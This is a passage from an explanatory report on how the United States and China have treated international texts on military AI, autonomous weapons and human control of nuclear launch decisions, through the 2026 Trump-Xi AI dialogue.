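Still, objections to the UN's authority can't be the whole explanation. Kratsios could have confined himself to the UN's powers, but he also ridiculed existential risk in September 2025 and "speculative risks" in New Delhi. Trump was still playing down the danger in September 2026, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). The administration also declined to back the second International AI Safety Report, which was not a UN project and had no power over anyone. If the UN's authority were the only problem, that report should have been easy to support.

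Both objections probably apply, with the objection to authority the stronger and more consistent. They are also connected, because an international body that documents a severe risk gives other governments an argument for international rules. An administration determined to avoid such rules might resist the documentation even if its own security officials privately agreed with much of it.

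## How have they treated texts on military AI?

Since 2023 governments have discussed military AI separately from these civilian texts, mainly at the REAIM summits, in the General Assembly's First Committee, and at Geneva meetings of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. The United States backed the main non-binding texts under Biden and has opposed them under Trump. China endorsed only the vaguest of the summit texts and has repeatedly abstained from UN votes on autonomous weapons.

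### The Hague, February 2023

The Netherlands and South Korea held the first REAIM summit on February 15 and 16, 2023, almost nine months before Bletchley. Governments there agreed a 25-point call to action. According to Courthouse News, they pledged to ensure that humans remain "responsible and accountable for decisions" when armed forces use AI. This is weaker than a promise of human control, because a commander can be accountable for an attack in which software picked the target. Human rights experts complained that the text was not binding and did not deal with AI-guided drones, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

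The United States and China both endorsed the 2023 REAIM Call to Action on military AI. The Government of the Netherlands published the official list of endorsers, *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023). The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023) counts 57 endorsing states, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. News reports give 60 or slightly more.

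A later Reuters story from 2026, Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, contradicts this by stating that China stayed out of a "blueprint for action" at both of the first two summits. But the Blueprint was the text of the second summit only, so the reporter seems to have conflated the two summits' texts. Lee's earlier Reuters story, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*, correctly reports that China endorsed the first text but not the second.

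### The American declaration

The United States also used the summit to launch a text of its own, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text in consultation with other governments and reissued it that November. Governments that endorse it accept that their armed forces should, among other things:

- review AI weapons for compliance with the laws of war
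- have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences, including weapons
- give each system a clearly defined use and test it rigorously throughout its life
- train the people who use it to understand its limits, so that they do not simply trust its output
- build in safeguards, including a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways

The last of these comes closest to the "issues of control" in the Bletchley Declaration. The Political Declaration bans no weapon, and nobody checks whether an endorser follows it. The final version dropped the first version's call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

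About thirty governments had joined by the time of the Bletchley summit, and more than fifty by late 2024. Most were American allies and partners, and neither China nor Russia had joined.

Beijing has not explained its absence in detail. At The Hague it recommended working through the United Nations, the South China Morning Post reported, and its representative warned against using AI to seek absolute military advantage, presumably referring to Washington. China probably objected more to the American authorship than to the commitments themselves, since its own 2021 position paper on military AI had called for human control of weapons. By endorsing, China would have accepted American rules for its armed forces, only months after the United States restricted chip exports partly to hold back the Chinese military.

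### Seoul, September 2024

South Korea hosted the second summit on September 9 and 10, 2024. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*, 61 of the 96 countries represented endorsed the summit's Blueprint for Action, including the United States. China took part but did not endorse it.

Lee reported that officials described the Blueprint as more action-oriented than the call to action. It also focused more on catastrophic risks. Governments agreed that humans should keep control of decisions on nuclear use and, as DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* notes, that AI must not help terrorists and others acquire weapons of mass destruction. So China endorsed the REAIM call to action, which was largely about accountability, but not the Blueprint, which named mass-casualty risks.

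Beijing almost certainly does not want to let AI launch nuclear weapons, although the headline of Fortune's report, about a refusal to sign a "ban", gives that impression. Two months after the refusal, Xi affirmed human control over nuclear use in his meeting with Biden in Lima. Russia's absence doesn't explain China's decision, because China had endorsed the call from The Hague without Russia. DW reported that the hosts had not invited Moscow because of the invasion of Ukraine.

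The most likely reason China didn't sign is the same as for the Seoul ministers' statement that May, which is that the text was more specific than the one it had accepted before. China's preference for the UN may also have contributed. A government that considers a summit the wrong forum might tolerate a vague statement from it but refuse one that resembles a set of rules. This is a guess, as Beijing has given no detailed public reason.

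### A Coruña, February 2026

The third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, attracted much less support. Dawn reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed its outcome document, *Pathways to Action*, at the summit. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean school of international studies, counted 40 later that month. The official list, the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), has since grown to 45 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Pakistan, but not the United States or China. RSIS noted that this was the first REAIM text that neither of them had endorsed.

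| Text | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | 57 (GCSP's count) | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | More than 50 by late 2024 | Yes, as author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| *Pathways to Action*, A Coruña, February 2026 | 45 | No | No |

The governments opened the document (REAIM, 2026) with the benefits of military AI, such as keeping personnel out of danger and protecting civilians better, then turned to its risks and set out 20 principles. According to Dawn, these include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments, robust testing, and training for the people who operate the systems. Governments would also share information about their national oversight "where consistent with national security", which lets any of them share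 nothing.

Nearly all the principles in *Pathways to Action* resemble those the United States had asked other countries to accept in its own Political Declaration. If the Trump administration disliked them, it would have to dislike much of the American text too. No official American explanation has surfaced. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quotes attendees and delegates as saying that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. That may explain why support fell among other governments, but it does less to account for Washington's own decision.

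Two weeks later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, so it was still willing to endorse some AI statements. But the A Coruña text covered how armed forces should behave, and the administration may have seen no reason to take even loosely worded advice on that from a summit. China's decision is easier to explain, because it had not endorsed the Seoul text either.

RSIS doubts that there will be a fourth summit, and thinks any such summit would have to focus on something other than outcome documents.

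### Recorded votes at the United Nations

The General Assembly has held recorded votes on two series of resolutions on military AI. Austria leads the older series, on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Assembly adopted the first of these resolutions in December 2023. The Netherlands and South Korea, which organised the first REAIM summit, started the second series in 2024. It covers military AI as a whole, from intelligence analysis to targeting.

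| Resolution | Yes–no–abstain | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 (First Committee) | 164–5–8 | Almost certainly yes | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 166–3–15 | Almost certainly yes | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 164–6–7 | No | Abstained |
| AI in the military domain, 2024 | 159–2–5 | Almost certainly yes | Almost certainly yes |
| AI in the military domain, 2025 | 167–5–5 | No | Almost certainly yes |

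The 2023 figures come from CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*; the full Assembly later passed that text by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists the votes against and abstentions for autonomous weapons in 2024, and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists them for both series in 2025. A country not listed as voting against or abstaining either voted yes or did not vote. The United States had fought hard over the wording in 2024, so it is unlikely to have skipped the vote.

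The American position changed between the 2024 and 2025 votes, after Trump took office. At least for autonomous weapons, the reason may instead be that the text changed. In 2024 the Assembly only arranged informal consultations in New York. In 2025 it asked the CCW's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", which gave an administration that opposed a treaty more to object to.

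But the United States also switched to no on AI in the military domain, where the 2025 resolution did little more than convene informal exchanges in Geneva. It also switched to no on subjects unrelated to AI. In 2024 the First Committee approved without a vote two texts on outer space, one on preventing an arms race and one on transparency, according to the United Nations' *In Nearly 50 Separate Recorded Votes, First Committee Approves 15 Drafts*. A year later the United States voted against resolutions on both subjects. Its no votes on military AI therefore look like part of a wider turn against UN disarmament texts, and they are poor evidence that US officials had reconsidered the dangers of AI weapons.

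American policy on a treaty changed much less. The Biden administration backed the 2024 resolution only after making sure it didn't start treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban, says the administration "vigorously opposed" such negotiations. Both administrations resisted binding rules, but only Biden's was willing to vote for more discussion of them.

The resolutions on autonomous weapons touch on very large harms. Their supporters worry about an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of such weapons to non-state groups, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. Any of these could contribute to a major war, but most could also lead to much smaller harms, and the resolutions don't distinguish between the two.

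In 2025 the United States also voted against a new resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, which the Assembly passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. France, Britain and Russia voted against it too, but China did not.

Support for action on autonomous weapons has held up without the United States. The First Committee passed the 2025 resolution with 156 votes in favour, according to *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October 2026 the total was 163, according to the title of the coalition's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total does not show how the United States or China voted.

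### What China would ban

China has said since 2018 that it favours banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development, and the ban would apply to very few weapons. In a paper for the CCW's expert group that year, it gave five characteristics of the weapons it had in mind:

1. The weapon carries enough force to kill.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
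3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and can expand its abilities beyond what people expected.

China repeated these characteristics in a 2022 paper that divides autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control and people can suspend it at any time.

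If a weapon must have all five characteristics to count as unacceptable, which is the natural reading, the ban would cover almost nothing an army would want to build. A drone that picks its own targets but can be recalled lacks the third characteristic. One that attacks only tanks lacks the fourth, and one whose software does not change in the field lacks the fifth. A weapon that attacks anything in sight would already break the laws of war, which require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians. China could therefore support this ban and still develop most of the weapons that campaigners want to prohibit.

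The definition suggests that Chinese officials had thought about loss of control five years before Bletchley, although it doesn't use that term. Its third and fifth characteristics together describe a machine that nobody can stop and that grows in ways nobody foresaw. The American declaration addresses the same danger by calling for a way to switch off a misbehaving system. Each government has therefore said in its own text that people should be able to stop an AI weapon, but the two have never set this out in any detail in a shared text.

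China's abstentions fit this position. A yes vote would have supported a process aimed at a much wider prohibition, while a no vote would have contradicted its stated support for a ban. China may also have abstained because of the forum. The CCW, which has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, works by consensus, so China has a veto there. It has only one vote in the UN General Assembly, where Austria's resolutions started a second set of talks. China apparently did not have these concerns about the resolutions on AI in the military domain, which lead to talks and reports rather than prohibitions.

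### The Geneva review conference, November 2026

In November 2023, the CCW's members told their expert group to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", Human Rights Watch reported, which left open whether it would be binding. On September 5, 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on November 16, then had to decide whether to start negotiations.

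A clear majority arrived wanting to. Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding agreement and only about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia, as reported by Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. The main proposal was to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Over five days, opponents reduced it almost word by word. The best account is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who plainly wanted a treaty but recorded the successive drafts:

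- By Thursday evening there were rival wordings on the table, with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol".
- On Friday afternoon a compromise appeared for a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand.
- During the night this became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two on Saturday morning the draft was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
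- By half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

The members finally agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) explains that they have two years to suggest rules, which could be legally binding or optional. Negotiators told NPR that this was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still function. That is true, but the new mandate adds little to the old one, under which the members had already spent three years drafting elements of an instrument whose status was undecided.

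Russia did the most to weaken the text at the end. It had blocked the agenda on the first day, and Løvold reports that it objected to the word "negotiate" after others had already given up a guaranteed treaty. The United States had worked with Russia at the conference and in September, when the two weakened the expert group's report. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the weakened outcome to opposition from big arms producers like the United States and Russia. It is unclear whether the United States would have accepted the two o'clock draft if Russia had.

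That same month, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. The administration could accept that principle in a conversation with its main rival and still refuse to let some 130 other governments turn it into law.

China does not appear in these accounts among the governments that weakened the text. That is weak evidence that China wanted a treaty, because Russia and the United States were already preventing one. If the talks produce a draft with real prohibitions by 2028, China will have to say whether it would accept a ban on weapons it might build.

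## What did Biden and Xi agree about AI and nuclear weapons in 2024?

On November 16, 2024, two months before leaving office, Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima during the APEC summit, and the two affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Lima statement addresses only nuclear war, whereas most of the AI texts that both governments backed either name no severe harm or mention one among many lesser problems. The statement is only one sentence long and came a year after the two governments first agreed to talk about AI.

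### From California to Geneva

Biden and Xi agreed to start those talks when they met at Woodside, near San Francisco, on November 15, 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. The two governments described the plan differently. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* notes that the White House wanted talks to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve safety, while Xinhua mentioned only a dialogue on AI, as one area for more cooperation. The paper warned that the talks could become a ritual airing of grievances and urged officials to seek early agreements, such as a common understanding that only humans can make nuclear launch decisions.

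At the talks in Geneva on May 14, 2024, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC", and the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry, according to SecurityWeek's *In First AI Dialogue, US Cites 'Misuse' of AI by China*. The Chinese delegation also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). Both sides accepted that AI brings risks as well as opportunities. Neither article mentions nuclear weapons.

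The delegations were also mismatched. The United States sent technology officials, led by Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side, ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, where AI was one issue among many. This may mean that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as diplomacy, though the Foreign Ministry would normally lead such talks whatever the subject. Helen Toner, an analyst at Georgetown University, told SecurityWeek that the real test would be whether the talks continued. No second round took place before Biden left office.

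### What Washington had already promised

The United States could agree to the Lima sentence without changing its policy. In 2022 it had joined Britain and France in pledging to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. That pledge covers more than the decision itself, since warnings and intelligence assessments also inform a leader's choice. The first version of the American political declaration on military AI contained similar wording, which was cut from the final one. In October 2024, a month before Lima, the Biden administration also wrote an explicit prohibition into a national security memo, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*.

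NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) notes that China had made no such statement before Lima. China's 2021 position paper had called for human control of weapons in general, but Beijing had not applied that principle to nuclear use in an agreement with Washington.

### Why did China come round?

China's reluctance seems to have had as much to do with nuclear talks as with AI. The two governments held arms control talks shortly before the Woodside summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*. China suspended the talks in July 2024, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan. That September, it declined to endorse the Seoul military AI summit's Blueprint for Action, whose provisions included human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

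In Lima, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether and how China's position had changed since Seoul. According to *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (Sullivan, 2024), he declined to speak for the Chinese side. He said, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," and left the reporters to draw their own conclusions. The Chinese government does not seem to have explained its position either.

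China may have accepted the agreement because it concerns who decides to use nuclear weapons and does not limit China's build-up. Sullivan distinguished arms control, which is about how many weapons a country has and where it puts them, from nuclear risk reduction, which covers practices that help avoid mistakes and miscalculation. China has long resisted arms control talks because its arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and it is still building. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis* (Sethi and Samudra, 2026) puts the increase at roughly a hundred warheads a year since 2023.

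It probably also helped that China was one of two equal parties in Lima, whereas in Seoul an American ally had presented it with a long document that dozens of other countries were endorsing. Xi may have wanted his last meeting with Biden to go well before he had to deal with Donald Trump. These explanations are all guesses, but the best-supported is that the text was narrow, since Beijing accepted the nuclear principle by itself only two months after declining a package that contained it.

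### The sentence in English and in Chinese

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House readout. Han and Yang's report for Xinhua gives the Chinese readout's wording as 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, roughly "human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons should be maintained". The verb 维持 (*weichi*) means to keep something going as it is. In both languages, the presidents were promising to continue an existing practice.

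The American readout states the need for human control in its own sentence, while the Chinese readout puts it in the last clause of a long sentence that also covers the AI dialogue, the two governments' UN resolutions and the promotion of AI for good. The Chinese wording is slightly ambiguous about whether the verb for "affirm" applies to that last clause or only to the clauses before it. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the Foreign Ministry's English translation beside the American text. In that translation, the clause becomes a separate sentence, and the presidents "stressed" the need for human control. "Stressed" is more emphatic than "affirmed" but sounds a little less like an agreement, though the difference is too small to mean much.

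The surrounding sentences differ more. According to the White House, Biden and Xi also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that they should develop military AI prudently. The main Chinese readout omits both points. A day later, China's Foreign Ministry spokesperson published a second account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which includes both in nearly the same words as the American readout. The negotiators had evidently agreed on the whole passage, but Beijing left the parts about risk out of its main account, perhaps to save space or because it preferred to talk about cooperation.

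| Official account | Verb for human control | Names AI in the words about nuclear use? | Includes AI risks and military AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House readout | "affirmed" | No | Yes |
| Chinese readout, in Chinese | 应维持, "should maintain" | No | No |
| Chinese readout, in English | "stressed" | No | No |
| Chinese spokesperson's overview | "affirmed" | No | Yes |
| Xinhua's news brief | "stressed" | Yes | No |

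Both governments published the nuclear commitment in almost identical terms, so it is nearly as firm as one in a joint statement. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it the one notable development in the American readout, which otherwise largely repeated the readout from Woodside.

### What the sentence leaves out

The presidents' commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. In both main readouts, the words about nuclear use directly follow a passage on AI but don't mention AI. Only the last document in the table, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), adds that humans should have control "instead of AI". Leaving AI out arguably makes the commitment wider, because a simple automatic trigger that follows fixed rules would break it, as would a machine-learning system.

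In most other ways the commitment is narrow. Nobody defined "human control", so it is unclear which human must decide, how much time that person needs or what they must understand. A president who approves a machine's recommendation after thirty seconds has arguably exercised human control. The commitment does not cover the use of AI to attack the other side's command systems, which could start a nuclear crisis even if humans control every launch decision. It also requires no reporting or inspections and sets no deadline. VOV World (2024), the Vietnamese state broadcaster, reported that it was unclear whether further talks or action would follow.

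### A launch decision, step by step

Nuclear command systems do a lot more than transmit an order. RSIS lists situational awareness, planning, decision-making, force management and command execution among their functions. Suppose that one country's satellites pick up what look like missile launches on the other side of the Pacific. The response might go roughly like this:

1. Sensors: satellites and radars collect heat and tracking signals. AI could filter out noise and decide which signals deserve attention.
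2. Warning: someone has to judge whether the signals are an attack, a test or a fault. AI could make that classification and attach a probability to it.
3. Analysis: officers work out where the missiles are heading, how long is left and which forces would survive. AI could produce these estimates in seconds, along with a guess at the enemy's intentions.
4. Advice: commanders present the leader with options. AI could draw up the options, predict the enemy's reply to each and rank them.
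5. Order: the leader decides whether to use nuclear weapons.
6. Launch: officers check that the order is genuine, pass it on and fire the weapons. AI could route the message, assign targets and guide the missiles.

The Lima sentence clearly requires human control only over the order to use nuclear weapons. Software could do all the work before that order, and a leader with ten minutes left to decide would have little to go on except its output. RSIS gives three reasons why this is dangerous. Developers have little data for training or testing such systems, so a model that performs well in simulations may fail in a real crisis. An adversary could corrupt the training data so that the model ignores a particular threat. People under pressure may also trust a machine's recommendation too much because it looks more objective than a colleague's opinion.

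The best-known false alarm of the Cold War shows why the earlier steps matter. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the report was a mistake and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. His job was to judge warnings, and he had no authority to launch. A government could replace an officer in his role with software and still keep the Lima commitment, as long as its leader gave the launch order. That replacement would be much harder to reconcile with the Western pledge of 2022, which covers actions critical to informing a decision.

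AI at these earlier steps could also prevent a war. The Soviet system had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missiles, an error that better software might have caught. So the narrow wording isn't simply a loophole, because both governments may want AI to help them recognise false alarms, and neither would want to promise a rival to do without that help. But the same tool could also cause a false alarm, and the Lima sentence sets no standard for its reliability.

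### Why outsiders cannot check compliance

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a person or a machine makes the decisions in a command bunker. A warning centre looks the same from the air whether its officers assess each alarm or merely approve whatever appears on the screen. Governments also build command and warning systems to be isolated and opaque, as RSIS notes, and the nuclear powers rarely disclose anything about them.

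Inspection would help less than it does with missiles. An inspector who saw the software on Monday could not be sure the same version was running on Tuesday. To convince the inspector, the owner would have to reveal how its command system works, which is the information an enemy would need to disable it. Even full access to the software would not show whether a leader had weighed a recommendation or simply accepted it. If a country launched a missile, outsiders might never learn how the decision was made. Each government therefore has to trust the other to comply and cannot prove its own compliance.

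### Did the statement cost anything?

Sullivan said that the United States and China had never made such a statement together, and that it gave them a foundation for work on both AI safety and nuclear risk. In his view, they had to start with basic principles and build from there. VOV World similarly noted that progress had been elusive on both nuclear arms and AI. The statement also matters because the commitment came from the presidents themselves. An official in either country who wanted to automate a launch decision would now have to explain why the president's published commitment no longer applied.

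However, neither government appears to have intended to automate nuclear launch. When asked, Sullivan said he did not believe there was an imminent threat. Leaders also have a strong motive to keep the launch decision for themselves, because it is the greatest power they have. The agreement may therefore not have changed what either government would have done anyway.

Sullivan answered that there was a long-term risk in two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on almost anything in these areas. That is a fair reason to welcome the agreement, but it makes the sentence valuable mainly for what might follow it. A better reply to the charge that it required no sacrifice is that a promise easy to keep today may become hard to keep if circumstances change. As missiles get faster and leaders have less time to decide, letting a machine respond will become more tempting, especially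 for a government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike. An existing promise would then have some value, though not much if it can't be verified.

Both governments gave up little by agreeing to the sentence, which also limits what it shows about their fears. It is good evidence that both regard an automated nuclear launch as unacceptable, since they chose to mention it and published the same words. It is weak evidence of whether either expected such a launch, and weaker evidence of how they see other severe AI risks, such as AI-made biological weapons.

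### The vote at the United Nations

A year later, other governments tried to get the nuclear powers to promise more. Mexico led a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The General Assembly's First Committee approved it by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on December 1, 2025, by a similar margin. The United States voted no and China abstained.

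The text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), goes well beyond the Lima agreement. The Assembly demands human control and oversight of the whole command, control and communications system, which would include sensors and warnings as well as the final order. It urges nuclear powers that have not done so to publish policies ruling out systems that start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. It also invites them to tell other governments voluntarily, within the limits of national security, how they carry out those policies. The preamble links malfunctions, hacking and misleading AI outputs to "serious and catastrophic outcomes", such as the accidental use of nuclear weapons.

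The United States opposed the resolution and China declined to support it, even though its preamble also takes note of their Lima affirmation and urges other governments to make similar ones. According to RSIS, the United States, Britain and France said the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command systems, and Russia thought it premature to discuss the subject in the Assembly before the nuclear powers had discussed it among themselves. RSIS says only that China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear powers.

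The American objection that the resolution leaves out AI's benefits is partly reasonable, since a government that plans to use AI to spot false alarms will be wary of a text that discusses such tools almost entirely as a danger. But the resolution demands that humans oversee those tools without forbidding them, which is close to what the United States had itself pledged in 2022. The United States therefore probably objected as much to the Assembly making demands about nuclear forces as to the wording. RSIS similarly interprets the votes as an attempt by the nuclear powers to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their conduct.

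Neither vote contradicts the Lima sentence, because the resolution covers much more. A government can insist that its leader makes the final decision and still reject UN instructions on how to run its early-warning system. China's abstention resembles its abstentions on autonomous weapons, where it also supported a narrow principle but did not vote for a broader text.

The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda again for the session that began in autumn 2026. There is no known record of a vote on a follow-up resolution.

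### The non-proliferation conference of 2026

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has 191 parties including the United States and China, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its members review it every five years. At the 2026 review conference, which ended in New York on May 22, the first draft of the outcome document included a reference to maintaining human control over nuclear weapons. The fourth draft dropped that reference and kept only a more general mention of discussing the risks and benefits of emerging technologies, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026).

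Russia seems to have caused the deletion. Sethi and Samudra report that the idea had unusually broad support, including from South Korea, Switzerland and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of developing countries. Russia called the reference unnecessary, and the drafters dropped it. InDepthNews reports that Russia alone had opposed the AI language in earlier drafts. Sethi and Samudra conclude that the nuclear-armed states as a group want to keep the question of human responsibility open as a bargaining chip, but that goes further than the evidence if only Russia objected.

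The American delegate said that the United States had been prepared to join the fourth draft, so it was willing to accept a document without the reference. That is weak evidence of its views on AI, because the draft covered the entire treaty and any government that wanted an agreement had to compromise. China's delegate regretted the lack of consensus, but the UN's account of the closing session does not record him mentioning AI. The conference's president decided not to put the draft to a decision, and the American delegate blamed Iran for the failure. It was the third review conference in a row to end without an agreed outcome.

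At a UN conference on December 4, 2026, the 75 countries committed to a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control (Lederer, 2026, *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use*). All nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, boycotted the conference. They reject the ban treaty, so we can't infer their views on AI from their absence.

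### Has the Trump administration reaffirmed the sentence?

Sullivan told reporters in Lima that he "obviously" had no assurance that Trump's team would carry out the agreement. The closest thing to a reaffirmation since then is Scott Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026. He said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. That principle would cover a nuclear strike, but neither of the quoted versions of the interview mentions nuclear weapons. Human involvement is also a weaker requirement than human control, since a person who only passes on a machine's order is still involved in the decision.

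It is unclear whether any Trump official has repeated the Lima sentence. Washington's vote against the UN resolution did not withdraw the sentence, because its stated objection was that the resolution neglected AI's benefits. Washington could easily repeat the sentence, which matches the older American pledge and requires no change to American forces.

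## What have Trump and Xi agreed about AI in 2026?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI and set up an incident channel for warning each other about serious incidents involving AI. Both governments published those two commitments in nearly the same words. Scott Bessent says the presidents also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions, but no known Chinese text confirms this.

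### Beijing, May

Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, the first trip to China by an American president in almost nine years. Americans heard about an understanding on AI from television interviews, which Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reprints. Bessent told CNBC that "the two A.I. superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In the same interview, he said Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, was a sudden jump in capability, and that he expected similar jumps from OpenAI and Google within months.

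Trump was less definite. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, he said they had talked about it, but that guardrails were hard to propose "when we are competing with each other". A moment later he said "we want to have some guardrails".

China made the formal announcement on May 19. Answering a reporter's question, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to start a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda for the dialogue. He spoke of developing AI and improving its governance, but did not mention keeping models from non-state actors.

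The White House fact sheet of May 17 seems to have left the dialogue out. Geopolitechs, writing at least two days later, after Guo's briefing, noted that the White House had not formally announced the dialogue and that Trump and Bessent had confirmed it only informally. In May, the Chinese and American accounts overlapped only on the plan to talk. China had issued an official statement with almost no content, while the Americans had described some content in interviews but not in an official text.

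### Four months to the first session

In May Bessent thought meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, but the first did not happen for four months. In July the governments still had not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, according to Quartz (2026). China expected to spend another month deciding which ministries to send, and wanted technical discussions rather than political ones.

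The delay may have come from how the two governments are organized rather than from reluctance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has a single body that can test AI models, speak for the security services, coordinate diplomacy and reach the top leaders. Each had to put together a delegation from several agencies, and would have to staff an incident channel the same way.

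In the meantime, Michael Kratsios met China's science minister, Yin Hejun, at a G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, according to Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*. Both governments also signed the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies there.

The first formal session took place in New York on September 20, as part of trade talks. Bessent led the American side and He Lifeng the Chinese side. Despite its title, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is about trade except for one closing sentence on AI. China's commerce ministry later described the session as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Biden administration had already held AI talks with China in Geneva in 2024, so the session was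 the first only under that mechanism.

The alert system the Americans proposed in New York was for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). American officials made the plan public before the presidents met, so the summit mostly confirmed what Bessent and He had already discussed.

### Washington, September

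Xi visited the United States from September 23 to 25. On the second day, Trump said that super intelligence, his name for AI, would be a big topic. But he said he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is" and that China took the same position. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) has the full remark.

Trump's description of China's position was only partly right. At the White House that day, Xi urged that AI stay under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). He also proposed that the two countries continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). But Xi did not ask in these remarks for joint limits on what companies build, so the two presidents may well have agreed on that point.

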